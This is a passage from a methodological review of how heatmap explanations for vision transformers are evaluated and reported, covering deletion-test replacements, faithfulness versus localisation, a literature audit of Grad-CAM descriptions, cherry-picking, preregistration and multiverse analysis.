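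The replacement raises a deeper objection. A photograph with a black hole in it may be unlike anything in the training set. When the probability falls, the model may have lost its evidence, or it may be reacting to the hole. The problem is visible in Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, who tested heatmaps from a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They repeated the deletion test with four replacements:

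| Heatmap | Black | White | Image's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The "black" used to replace patches was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans. With this replacement, even the best method beat random order by only 0.009. Attention masking stops the transformer from attending to a patch, so no replacement is needed, and the advantage over random order grew to 0.176.

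Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but their table supports a narrower claim. Among the six methods they compared this way, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which adds gradients to attention rollout, take the top two places in every column, and HiResCAM always comes last. The top two swap places, but by margins well within their confidence intervals. The replacement mainly changes whether the test can distinguish a good heatmap from a random one, so a paper that used only black patches might have concluded that all the methods were useless.

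Another setting is whether the heatmap is computed for a specific class, as it is in Grad-CAM but not in attention rollout. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion score with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than attention rollout's 0.413. At least in this study, much of Grad-CAM's lead seems to have come from targeting a specific class. The study covers only one model, which classified just 57% of the test scans correctly, so it can't show which method is best elsewhere.

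One reply to the objection about strange images is to retrain the model on them. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the highlighted pixels from the training images, trains a new network on the result and measures how far its accuracy falls. The altered images are no longer unfamiliar to the new network, but it may learn to use different evidence from the original. If the original recognised boats by the water, a faithful heatmap would highlight the water and ROAR would delete it. The new network could then learn to recognise the hull instead, so its accuracy would hardly fall and the faithful heatmap would get a poor score. As Tomsett and colleagues note, ROAR also can't assess individual heatmaps, and it requires a lot of computing.

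ROAD keeps the original network and fills the gaps more gently, with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise. This makes the altered image look more natural, but the neighbours may restore some of the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. Blurring has the same weakness. In the example with the dog, suppose that blackening the head does more damage than blackening the body, but that a blurred head is still recognisable while a blurred body loses its fur. These are the deletion curves for two heatmaps that disagree only about which of the two comes first:

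| Replacement | Head first | Score | Body first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Blur | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.475 |

The head-first heatmap wins with black patches and loses with blurred ones, although neither the model nor the heatmaps have changed.

Something similar happened in the wafer audit when Jia and colleagues replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the image instead of zeros. Attention rollout on the ViT went from 0.221 to 0.693 and dropped from first place to third, while Grad-CAM on the ResNet went from 0.486 to 0.559 and moved from third to first. Zero is arguably the better choice for wafers because it is the background value, and blurring may leave a compact cluster of defects visible. Jia and colleagues don't give scores for random order with blurring, so it's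 unclear whether rollout still beat chance.

A faithfulness score depends on a definition of "absent", just as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value do, so it can't show which definition is right.

### A better view of the wound

A configuration that does well on localisation can do badly on faithfulness. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with attention rollout on a network that outlines diabetic foot ulcers in photographs. For Grad-CAM, 87% of the total score fell inside the ulcer's outline, compared with 10% for rollout. Grad-CAM's highest pixel was inside the outline in 96% of images, compared with 87% for rollout. Rollout's thresholded heatmap overlapped the ulcer slightly more than Grad-CAM's, but both overlaps were close to zero.

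Asare and colleagues combined deletion and insertion into one faithfulness score and found that rollout did better, at −0.069 against −0.116. The difference was small, 0.15 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.038 on 200 images. An earlier sample of 50 images gave a p-value of 0.058, and they write that they had to enlarge the sample to establish significance. Deciding when to stop collecting data is one of the original examples of researcher degrees of freedom. If there were no real difference, testing at both sizes and accepting either result would give a false positive about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

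Both faithfulness scores are also negative. Asare and colleagues describe the score as insertion minus deletion and treat values closer to zero as more faithful. If both tests used the same replacement, a negative difference means that reversing the heatmap's order would have improved the score, and that a random order would have beaten both methods on average. Without a random control, we can't tell whether rollout was faithful or just less misleading than Grad-CAM. The study still shows that two reasonable scores can favor different methods.

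The wafer audit found a similar split in a second collection, photographs of manufactured objects with hand-marked defects. The ViT's heatmaps overlapped most with the defects, at 0.244 against 0.102 to 0.141 for the other three networks, but had the worst deletion score, 0.770. This comparison is weaker because the heatmaps explain different networks, and some networks' confidence falls more slowly than others' as pixels are removed, whatever the order.

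A third property, stability, measures how little a heatmap changes when someone slightly alters the image. It can't replace either of the other two, because a heatmap that never changes gets a perfect score. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, but it hit the object in 64% of images, barely more often than a random point.

### Agreement with radiologists

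In medical imaging, researchers often judge heatmaps against outlines drawn by experts. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022), a well-known example, compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. Grad-CAM generally located the findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a human benchmark set by other radiologists. The gap was widest for findings that were small or complicated in shape. The study used CNNs, so its rankings are now mainly of historical interest to people who work with vision transformers.

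Heatmaps are still commonly judged by how well they match a human-drawn outline, but a low score can mean either that the heatmap is wrong or that the classifier relies on something outside the outline. Suppose a classifier detects a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap highlights the tube and misses the radiologist's outline of the lung. A heatmap that highlights the lung scores higher, but it is more dangerous because it hides that the classifier would miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

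A high score is also ambiguous, since a heatmap may cover a lesion simply because the lesion is the brightest thing in the scan. In Poolpol and colleagues' example of a malignant tumour, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, yet their average deletion scores with attention masking differed substantially. More careful outlines wouldn't solve this, because they would describe the disease more precisely but give no information about the classifier.

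Localisation is still the right measure when the purpose is to find the object. A hospital that wants software to direct a radiologist's attention to a possible lesion may not care what the classifier used, as long as the heatmap marks the right area. The hospital should then describe the marked area as a detected lesion, not as the reason for the prediction.

### When a score may choose

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, show how much depends on the score that does the choosing. Their method, BiCAM, combines attention and gradients from the last layers of a ViT. They tried several numbers of layers and several temperatures, a setting that makes the attention weights more or less even. These are their results on PASCAL VOC 2012, with higher values better for both scores:

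| Setting | Overlap with object | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, temperature 2 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| 12 layers, temperature 2 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| 4 layers, temperature 2 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| 8 layers, temperature 1 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| 8 layers, temperature 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

The faithfulness score is the area under the curve when patches are removed from least to most important, minus the area when the order is reversed. Su and Luo chose 8 layers and a temperature of 2, the settings that give the best overlap. If they had chosen by faithfulness, they would have raised the temperature to 3 and lost almost half the overlap.

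The chosen row reappears in the paper's main results on the same dataset, where BiCAM beats its closest rival by 0.370 to 0.356 on overlap and by 0.463 to 0.427 on faithfulness. Only the chosen setting beats the rival on overlap, so that lead is hard to interpret. The lead in faithfulness is more convincing because every setting in the table would have won. BiCAM also led on both scores on two other datasets, which is better evidence if the settings were chosen using only VOC.

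A more reliable procedure would start with the purpose of the heatmap. Someone who wants to know which parts of a wafer map the model needs could decide, before making any heatmaps, to use deletion, setting 5% of the pixels to zero at a time and tracking the probability of the predicted class. They would score every configuration on one set of images, keep the best, and test only that one on new images. They would have to do this on the model they want to explain, since rankings transfer poorly between architectures.

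The result on the new images needs a control, because a deletion score can't be interpreted alone. In the breast MRI study, a score of 0.34 would have been unremarkable with black patches but excellent with attention masking. The simplest control is deleting in random order. For coarse methods, heatmaps from other images are a better control because they have the same blobs in the wrong places. Repeating the test with a second way of replacing the deleted regions would show whether the heatmap's advantage over the control depends on the first.

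Of the configurations tried, the one chosen this way best predicts which pixels lower this model's output when set to zero. This is true only on average, so anyone using a heatmap to inform a decision about one patient should also run the deletion test on that patient's scan. If no configuration beats the control on the first set of images, the score gives no reason to prefer any of them.

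## How often do published papers say enough to rebuild their heatmaps?

Other people can check a heatmap only if researchers report the configuration they chose. Wall and colleagues examined how often researchers do this when they use Grad-CAM on vision transformers. On 17 April 2026, they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both. They kept about 550 papers from the CVF open-access repository (which hosts computer vision conferences such as CVPR and ICCV), the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and the journal IEEE Access. They removed papers that hadn't applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer, and added earlier papers whose methods the others relied on. They read and coded the resulting 175 papers.

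| What the authors cited or explained | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited only Grad-CAM or related methods designed for CNNs | 101 | 58% |
| Justified using it on a ViT, or cited a ViT version as their method | 26 | 15% |
| Cited a ViT version without making clear that they had used it | 18 | 10% |
| Cited only the pytorch-grad-cam code repository | 17 | 10% |
| Cited nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

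The original Grad-CAM instructions start from a convolutional layer, so a reader of one of the 101 papers would have to find the missing choices elsewhere in the text or guess them.

The categories overlap more than the table suggests. In the supplement's coding table, 14 of the 17 papers that cited the repository also cited a CNN method, and seven cited a ViT version in passing. The supplement also lists two papers that adopted the version in Plug-and-Play VQA, a system that answers questions about images, but the main text lists only one. Counting both would bring the second row to 27 papers instead of 26. Neither issue changes the overall results much.

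### Heatmaps that do a job get better descriptions

Wall and colleagues also coded what each heatmap was for. In 135 papers it was only an illustration. In 23 it was a working part of a larger method, for example to decide which patches to hide or to give a rough location for an object that another program then outlined. The other 17 used heatmaps for quantitative analysis. Combining these codes with the citations in the supplement shows a large difference:

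| Use of the heatmap | Papers | Explained or adopted a ViT version |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 135 | 5 (4%) |
| Part of a method | 23 | 18 (78%) |
| Quantitative analysis | 17 | 4 (24%) |

The overall rate of 15% therefore averages two quite different habits. Authors usually explain the heatmap when their method depends on it, presumably because the method wouldn't make sense otherwise, but they almost never do when they add one as a figure.

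The missing details matter when a paper uses a heatmap as evidence that its model relies on the right part of a scan. A heatmap that only illustrates the paper arguably needs less explanation.

### Gaps in the best descriptions

Of the 26 papers, 13 introduced or adequately described a distinct ViT version of Grad-CAM, and the other 13 adopted one of these versions. Eight adopted the version from ALBEF, the vision-language model with two official recipes, and three adopted the one by Chefer, Gur and Wolf. One paper adopted the version from Plug-and-Play VQA, and one adopted the version from the CLIP segmentation method of Lin and colleagues. No paper in the collection adopted any of the other nine.

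Six of the 13 versions start from token features and seven from attention weights. These are the best descriptions in the audit, yet Wall and colleagues note at least one missing or ambiguous detail in ten of them:

| Purpose of the method | Starting point | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Finding important parts of a video | MLP features | Whether they come from before or after the block's final addition |
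| Explaining a ViT classifier (Chefer, Gur and Wolf) | Last attention layer | The exact array and how to combine the heads |
| Classifying lung nodules | Token features | Which array, and how the result becomes a picture |
| Creating images that fool ViTs | Features times gradients | Which array, and what happens to [CLS] |
| Answering questions about images | Cross-attention | Which layer |
| Finding the object a phrase refers to | Cross-attention | The exact gradient target |
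| Segmenting objects named in free text | An attention map for each class | The layer, heads and words behind the map |
| Testing whether models link words to regions | An attention map | Whether it is self-attention or cross-attention, and how to combine heads |
| Segmenting many objects with CLIP | Normalised tokens | What happens to [CLS] |
| Diagnosing errors in vision-language models | Image features | Where in the block they come from |

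Even a printed formula may not be enough. In the lung nodule system, Xue and colleagues compute a weight $w_x$ for each image token $x$ by averaging the gradients over its features. As Wall and colleagues reproduce it, the map is then

$$\text{Map} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_x w_x A^x\Big)$$

where $A^x$ is the token's list of features. But adding up over the tokens leaves one number per feature and none for any patch. Take two patches with features $(2, -2, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$, both with a weight of 0.5. The formula gives $(1.5, 0, 0.5)$, three numbers that can't colour two patches.

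A reader could repair this by adding up each patch's weighted features, which gives 0 for the first patch and 1.5 for the second. It would also be reasonable to take the length of each patch's weighted feature vector, which gives 1.41 and 0.87. The choice of repair changes which patch is hotter, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

The name "Grad-CAM" can also mislead a reader who uses it to fill in the gaps. Five of the seven attention-based versions multiply each attention weight by its own gradient, instead of averaging the gradients first. Suppose one head gives two patches attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, with gradients of 0 and 1. Averaging the gradients gives a weight of 0.5 and patch scores of 0.3 and 0.2, so the first patch is hotter. Multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient gives scores of 0 and 0.4, so the second patch is hotter.

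### What the audit did not measure

Wall and colleagues coded citations and descriptions but didn't try to regenerate the heatmaps from released code, so none of these percentages is the share of heatmaps that someone could rebuild. Researchers who cite only the original Grad-CAM paper might still name the layer, array and gradient target in the text, and those who cite only pytorch-grad-cam might publish a script that settles every choice. But researchers who adopt an incomplete ViT version leave the same details unspecified unless they fill them in. The true share could be higher or lower than 15%.

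The coding also required judgement. Where a description was incomplete, Wall and colleagues inferred the likely choices from context, and they acknowledge that some classifications are debatable. They don't report who coded the papers, how many people did so, or whether the coders agreed. At least one entry is inconsistent. The main text lists Xue and colleagues among those whose treatment of [CLS] is unclear, but the supplement notes that they explicitly removed it. By contrast, in the systematic review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2026), Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues had two people extract the data independently and then resolve their differences.

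Still, the main result could hold even if many papers were miscoded. If 30 of the 101 papers in the largest category belonged with the 26, the share that explained or adopted a ViT version would rise to 32% but remain a minority.

How far the result applies outside these venues is less clear. The audit is a preprint, and it leaves out most medical journals and several large machine learning conferences. Including earlier papers that others relied on probably raised the 15% slightly, because those papers were included for having introduced a ViT version. The search also missed papers that used Grad-CAM without mentioning it in searchable text.

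The audit isn't evidence of cherry-picking either. Authors who wrote only "we use Grad-CAM" may have run a library's default once and published the result, and a complete description doesn't rule out that its authors tried all 156 maps of their photograph first.

### Reporting in other fields

An older survey, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), covers explanations of all kinds, not just heatmaps. It collected 606 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and 312 of the papers introduced a method for explaining models. About one in three of those 312 evaluated the method only by showing individual examples that looked reasonable, and one in five tested it with users.

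These figures cover how papers evaluate their methods, not how fully they describe them, but the two problems make each other worse. If a few examples are the only evidence for a method, readers need to be able to produce more, and they can't do that from an incomplete description. The survey ends just as vision transformers were appearing, so it can't show whether people proposing methods today are more careful.

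Recent reviews suggest that researchers in medical imaging still usually evaluate heatmaps by looking at them. Al-Hammad and colleagues reviewed 61 dental studies published between 2022 and 2026, 36 of which used Grad-CAM. Qualitative assessment was the most common way to evaluate an explanation, used in 27 studies. Six studies formally compared the highlighted area with a marked region or something similar, and none tested faithfulness as the review defines it. Of the 61 studies, 56 checked in some way whether the highlighted area was anatomically plausible, but most of these checks were qualitative.

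They also report that many papers omitted methodological details, but don't say how many papers or which details. Their review may understate the problem, because they only accepted studies that reported enough information for data extraction. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, which covers photographs, found that 47 of 127 studies described an explanation method. Of these, 31 used Grad-CAM, typically to illustrate where the model was focusing. Neither review shows how many heatmaps a reader could rebuild.

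A usable description can be short. *CBAM-Enhanced DenseNet121 for Multi-Class Chest X-Ray Classification with Grad-CAM Explainability* (2026) covers the layer, the class, the weighting, the enlargement, the colour scale and the opacity of the overlay in three sentences. Its phrase "the final convolutional layer" is ambiguous in a DenseNet, but the paper also gives the layer's name in the code, `conv5_block16_concat`, which identifies the full stack of channels.

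Even so, "class score" could mean the logit or the probability. The researchers also trained the network three times with different random seeds, so anyone rebuilding a heatmap would need to know which of the three networks produced it. The network is also a CNN, and describing Grad-CAM for a ViT would take another sentence or two because it requires more choices.

### An attempt to rebuild the pictures

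Trying to regenerate the heatmaps from a sample of published papers would answer this question most directly. A literature search found no study that had done this for more than one paper, although one may exist.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) is the single case. It repeated the main experiments of Wang and Wang's 2022 NeurIPS paper, which proposed subtracting a weighted mix of the competing classes' heatmaps from a class's own heatmap. For Grad-CAM without the ReLU, this amounts to differentiating the class's probability instead of its logit.

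The original paper had no link to working code, so Eriksson and colleagues had to work out many details themselves. They later found a repository with some of the training code and learned from it that the network used batch normalisation, which the paper hadn't mentioned. The paper also had an error in one equation and gave the wrong limit for the size of the pixel changes in one experiment. It said 0.001, but the original authors told them the limit was 0.003.

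Eriksson and colleagues mostly reproduced the numerical results. In one test, they kept only the regions that supported the second most likely class and blurred the rest. Before the blurring, that class had on average 29% of the probability shared by the top two classes. Its share rose to 76% with the new version of Grad-CAM but only to 46% with the ordinary one. The original paper reported a similar pattern.

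The new heatmaps, however, had much larger areas of negative evidence than the published ones. Wang and Wang had claimed that ordinary methods give much larger positive areas than negative ones, but the new Grad-CAM maps showed the reverse in every image selected for the comparison. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams displayed the scores differently, but can't confirm it because the original paper didn't describe that step.

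The way the scores were displayed could be enough to cause this. White marked zero in the new maps, so every negative score was blue, whereas min-max scaling can turn mildly negative scores red.

Eriksson and colleagues had also trained their own copy of the network and used different photographs, and either change, like the display, could have altered the heatmaps. They replaced the photographs because the original ones no longer met the requirement that the second most likely class have a probability above 0.1. The case shows that a paper's numbers can be reproducible when its pictures aren't, but not how common this is.

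They also extended the method to a ViT, using the output of a late attention block for Grad-CAM. Most of the maps were nonsense and seemed unrelated to the image. They found a few good examples, but say these were rare and that they picked them from whichever attention blocks gave coherent maps for those images. This is a documented case of choosing the layer by how the map looks. Without their explanation, a reader could easily have taken the examples for typical results.

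## What must a paper report for its heatmaps to be checkable?

Most of the ViT heatmaps that Eriksson and colleagues made were nonsense. Readers know this only because the paper explains how the few good ones were picked, and that sentence or two kept the figure from misleading anyone. Papers could prevent other misunderstandings about as briefly, though each requires different information. A reader may reproduce the wrong heatmap, mistake a hand-picked heatmap for a typical one, or trust a heatmap that would have looked much the same if the model had learned nothing.

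### Rebuilding the picture

Take the caption "Grad-CAM visualisation of our ViT" under a photograph of a terrier. If the model is a ViT-B/16, at least 384 recipes fit that caption. There are 192 combinations of block, representation, weighting and order of head-summing and ReLU, and each can use either the logit or the probability. Four facts are enough to narrow this down to one:

| Fact added to the caption | Recipes that still fit |
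|---|---|
| None | 384 |
| Block 12 | 32 |
| Output of the first layer normalisation | 4 |
| Gradient of the class logit | 2 |
| Gradients averaged over the patches | 1 |

Some of the 384 recipes give blank or nearly identical pictures, so there are fewer than 384 distinct heatmaps. But the table shows that the missing details would take little text to report. For example, "Grad-CAM on the LN₁ output of block 12, with patch-averaged gradients of the class logit" takes 15 words.

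Those 15 words fix the formula. To get the same picture, a reader also needs the trained weights, the image as the model received it, and the display steps. A complete specification might look like this, with invented details:

> This Grad-CAM heatmap is for the logit of "soft-coated wheaten terrier", the model's top prediction. The model is a ViT-B/16 in evaluation mode, from the final checkpoint of training run 2 of 3. We resized the image's shorter side to 256 pixels, took a 224×224 centre crop and applied standard ImageNet colour normalisation. The supplement contains the checkpoint file and gives the image's file name. We took activations and gradients at the output of the first layer normalisation in block 12 of 12 and removed [CLS] from both. We then averaged each channel's gradients over the 196 patch tokens, weighted the channel's activations by that average, summed the channels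 and applied ReLU. We arranged the scores row by row in a 14×14 grid, enlarged it to 224×224 by bilinear interpolation and divided by the maximum. The overlay uses the viridis scale from 0 to 1 at 50% opacity. The code is `figure3.py` in release 1.0, which comes with a list of package versions.

Each entry prevents a particular mistake. These are the ones that are easiest to overlook:

| Missing entry | What can go wrong |
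|---|---|
| Training run and checkpoint | The reader explains a different network, which may be equally accurate but have a different heatmap |
| Evaluation mode | Random changes that help during training stay switched on, and the heatmap differs from run to run |
| Resizing and cropping | The patch boundaries fall in different places on the dog |
| Class | In a photograph with two objects, the reader explains the wrong one |
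| Treatment of [CLS] | The scores may land one patch away from where they belong |
| Scaling and colour range | A weak map looks strong, or a score of zero gets a warm colour |
| Package versions | A library has changed a default since the paper came out |

For Integrated Gradients, a paper needs to report the baseline, the number of steps along the path, and whether the baseline is inserted before or after the program subtracts the average colour. For LIME, it needs to report the segmentation algorithm and its settings, the number of altered copies of the image, and the random seed. When a method can run for as long as the user likes, Hinns and colleagues recommend stating the limit as a number of evaluations instead of a time, because a fast computer completes more evaluations per minute than a slow one.

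The 15-word version fits in almost any caption and the full one fits in a supplement, despite the usual objection that papers lack space. Wall and colleagues accept that not every paper can derive its own version of Grad-CAM, so they allow a citation instead. The cited work must specify the representation, the gradient target, the aggregation and how the result is mapped back to image space. The citing authors must say where they depart from it and how they filled any gaps in its description, which matters because most of the ViT versions in the audit had gaps.

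Released code may not contain all this information. A script that starts from the checkpoint and ends with the printed figure is probably the most useful thing authors can publish, but a repository may hold only part of the work, like the one Eriksson and colleagues found. Wall and colleagues accept a link to a repository in place of a description only if the relevant choices are clearly described.

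Running the same code on another computer also repeats any mistakes in it. Alber's listing for Integrated Gradients, for example, omits a division, and a reader can recognise this as a mistake only by comparing the code with a written formula. If a paper publishes both, readers can check each against the other.

### Showing how the picture was chosen

A perfect specification can describe the most flattering of 156 maps just as well as the only map that anyone made. To tell the difference, a reader needs to know how many configurations the researchers tried, how they chose one, and how they chose the images. That might read:

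> We compared ten configurations (blocks 8 to 12, two weightings) on 40 development images and kept the one with the best deletion score. The figure shows 12 images we drew at random from 1,000 test images. The supplement shows 30 more and the ten with the worst scores.

A few random examples can expose a poor method. If a method highlights the right object in only 20% of photographs, four random examples will all look good with a probability of $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. Hand-picked examples can all come from that 20%. Random examples can also reveal less frequent failures, but more of them are needed to do so reliably. If a method fails on one photograph in ten, a panel of 12 random examples contains at least one failure 72% of the time, and a panel of 30 does so 96% of the time. That is a reason to put the larger panel in the supplement and deliberately add the worst cases.

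No one can fully verify such a statement, because researchers can leave out alternatives or criteria that influenced the choice, which Hinns and colleagues call "omittance". But an author who tried 156 maps can leave out the number in good conscience only if no one asks for it, and would have to lie to answer "one".

Researchers can also change the criterion after seeing the results. In a variant of the loan example from Hinns and colleagues, the bank again says that it prefers explanations that change as few features as possible. The best explanation by that criterion changes two features, the applicant's income and gender. The bank would rather show one that changes three features but leaves gender alone. That explanation is better if the bank instead measures distance on rescaled features, because its distance is 1.025 and the other's is 1.044. The bank can therefore look at all the explanations,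 pick the one it likes and claim that distance was the criterion all along. A researcher whose preferred heatmap scores worse than another in a deletion test with black patches could do the same by switching to blurred patches.

Preregistration is meant to prevent this. Researchers write down their hypothesis and analysis before they see the results, and deposit the plan with a registry that records the date. For a heatmap, the plan would specify the configuration, the rule for selecting images, the claim and the result that would count against it. If the method uses random numbers, the plan can also specify the seeds. Hinns and colleagues suggest declaring seeds in advance or averaging over several, so that nobody can choose a seed because it gives a favorable result.

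Registering a plan in advance may not prevent cherry-picking, because heatmaps take seconds to make and many test images are public. Someone could try many configurations first and then register the one that gave the best results, which would make the plan worthless. It is safer to have someone else supply the images after the researchers have frozen their configuration. This is too much trouble for a heatmap that only illustrates a paper, but reasonable for one meant to support a claim that a medical device is safe.

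### Showing the alternatives as well

Even a preregistered plan covers only one configuration. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares the possible analyses to the leaves of a decision tree and notes that a preregistered result is still a single leaf. If a team preregisters block 12 and the heatmap highlights the dog, readers know that the team didn't choose the block to suit the result, but not whether the heatmap from block 11 would have highlighted the grass.

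In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, researchers list every decision in the analysis and the reasonable options for each, then run all the combinations and report all the results. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) counts an option as reasonable only if it has firm theoretical and statistical support. According to *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), a multiverse analysis shows how much the researchers' freedom affects the outcome, whereas an ordinary sensitivity analysis is usually meant to show that one particular assumption doesn't bias it.

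Machine learning researchers have started to use multiverse analysis. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) applied it to a published comparison of optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, and found that claims about which optimiser was better depended heavily on the learning rate. Its second case study examined why training with large batches of images sometimes gives worse networks, and found that the effect of batch size also depended on the learning rate. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) cites a tool for registering multiverse analyses, which would combine them with preregistration, and a paper that uses them to prevent "fairness hacking".

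For heatmaps, the closest thing is Wall and colleagues' grid of the terrier, which shows the alternatives side by side. However, it covers only one photograph, gives no numerical summary, and doesn't first exclude configurations that make no sense.

A proper multiverse analysis would first remove the eight maps from F3 to F6 in the last block, because the patch rows there can't affect the logit. This leaves 136 of the 144 maps that use gradients. The analysis would then take a random sample of photographs and compute a quantity relevant to the claim for every map, such as the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the dog.

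A specification curve can then show the results in one figure. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes it as a plot of the results in order of size, with the decisions behind each one shown alongside. Suppose that 40 of the 136 configurations put more than half of the heat on the dog, and that all 40 come from blocks 5 to 8. A paper with these results can fairly say that heatmaps from the middle of the network highlight the dog. It can't say that the model relies on the dog unless it also gives a reason to believe the middle blocks over the others.

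The 40 maps out of 136 don't mean there is a 29% chance that the model uses the dog, because many of the 136 are near-copies of each other and adding more blocks of the same kind would change the percentage. Configurations that measure different things, such as logit maps and probability maps, should have separate curves, because a difference between them isn't necessarily instability.

Adding configurations can make a multiverse worse. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reports a dispute in political and social research in which Auspurg criticised a very large multiverse for consisting mostly of inferior combinations, which made the findings look more uncertain than they were. It recommends that independent experts check the list of options before anyone runs the analysis. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) likewise warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects,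 and that no multiverse is the "correct" one. A heatmap method could look stable or unreliable depending on whether its supporters chose the options carefully or its critics chose them carelessly. A paper therefore needs to give its reasons for including each option.

### What a full grid costs

Each decision multiplies the number of possible analyses, so five decisions with four options each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$. LIME usually runs the model about a thousand times per heatmap, so trying every analysis on a single photograph would take about a million runs.

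Grad-CAM takes much less computation than this suggests, so computing time is a poor reason to try only one layer. To differentiate the logit, a computer works backwards through the network and computes the gradient at every layer. One forward and one backward pass therefore provide everything needed for all 136 maps, and one more backward pass does the same for the probability versions. The rest is simple arithmetic on stored numbers.

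For slower methods, researchers can draw a random sample of combinations. If they run 100 of the 1,024 and record how many highlight the dog, the standard error of that share is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

That is accurate enough to distinguish a result that holds under nearly all combinations of analysis choices from one that holds under only a few. Retraining is the exception because it takes so much compute. A group that can train its network only once can't include training runs in its multiverse, and should limit its claims to that trained network.

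A shared convention would be even simpler, because researchers who all used the same layer and weighting would have nothing to choose and little to report. Hinns and colleagues recommend shared standards within high-stakes fields such as banking, because fewer free choices leave less room for selective reporting.

If a field made a bad default compulsory, every paper would contain the same mistake, and the agreement between papers would make it look like a finding. For *Saliency Cards*, a proposal for documenting heatmap methods, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) interviewed a radiologist who was worried about the black baseline that Integrated Gradients often uses. Black pixels in an X-ray can be a sign of a fracture, and with that baseline the heatmap would mark them as unimportant.

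A reasonable compromise is to require a map made with the default settings, while allowing others alongside it. For Grad-CAM on a ViT, the obvious default is the setting in the pytorch-grad-cam example, which uses the LN₁ output of the last block with patch-averaged gradients. Readers can then compare the two maps to see how much the paper's choice of settings mattered. If the maps differ, the paper has to explain why its own is better, and "it was clearer" will not be very convincing when readers can see both.

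### Testing the claim

A heatmap can be easy to reproduce, honestly chosen and stable across the multiverse of analysis choices, and still depend mostly on the edges in the photograph. The controls that help most to detect this are a heatmap from a copy of the network with random weights and a heatmap for a different class that is also in the picture.

Suppose that researchers take photographs with a dog and a cat and measure the average share of the heatmap that falls on the dog. These are two invented outcomes:

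| Heatmap | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, "dog" | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Trained network, "cat" | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Random weights, "dog" | 0.55 | 0.30 |

A paper that reported only the top row would look the same under outcomes A and B. In outcome A, the heatmap for "cat" also highlights the dog, and most of the 0.62 would appear without any training. In outcome B, the heatmap depends strongly on both the class and the training. This rules out the simplest way for a heatmap to be uninformative, but doesn't prove that it is faithful.

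The researchers should choose the other class before making the maps, and it shouldn't be a close relative, such as another breed of terrier. They should also state how they drew the random weights.

Readers can run further tests if the paper includes the raw scores, meaning the 14×14 grid before ReLU, enlargement and scaling. With these, they can see how strong the map was, see any evidence against the class that ReLU removed, and try another colour scale. The raw scores would have let Eriksson and colleagues check their suspicion that the two teams differed only in how they displayed the scores.

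Such files are small. A grid has 196 numbers, which take up 784 bytes at the usual precision of four bytes per number. All 136 maps of one photograph take up about 107 kilobytes, and those of 1,000 photographs take up about 107 megabytes.

The wording of the claim has to match the array that the map came from. Wall and colleagues stress that maps from token features, attention weights and cross-attention may look alike but don't explain the same thing. These are examples of captions that stay close to what was computed:

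| Source of the map | A caption that it can support |
|---|---|
| Patch tokens, weighted by gradients of the logit | "Patches with high scores for 'terrier' under Grad-CAM at block 12" |
| Attention from [CLS], weighted by gradients | "Patches that [CLS] drew on in block 12, weighted by the effect on the 'terrier' logit" |
| Cross-attention for one word | "Patches that the word 'dog' drew on when the model compared the image with this caption" |

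All three claims are less interesting than "the model focuses on the dog", but they are harder to get wrong. Anyone who wants to make the more interesting claim can add an experiment that supports it. For maps from vision-language models, Wall and colleagues also want authors to report the words involved and whether they averaged over words, heads or layers.

When a heatmap feeds into a larger system, for instance to select the object that another program outlines, computing it from a different layer can change the system's output. The paper should therefore specify how the heatmap is computed alongside the main method rather than in a figure caption.

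### What existing standards cover

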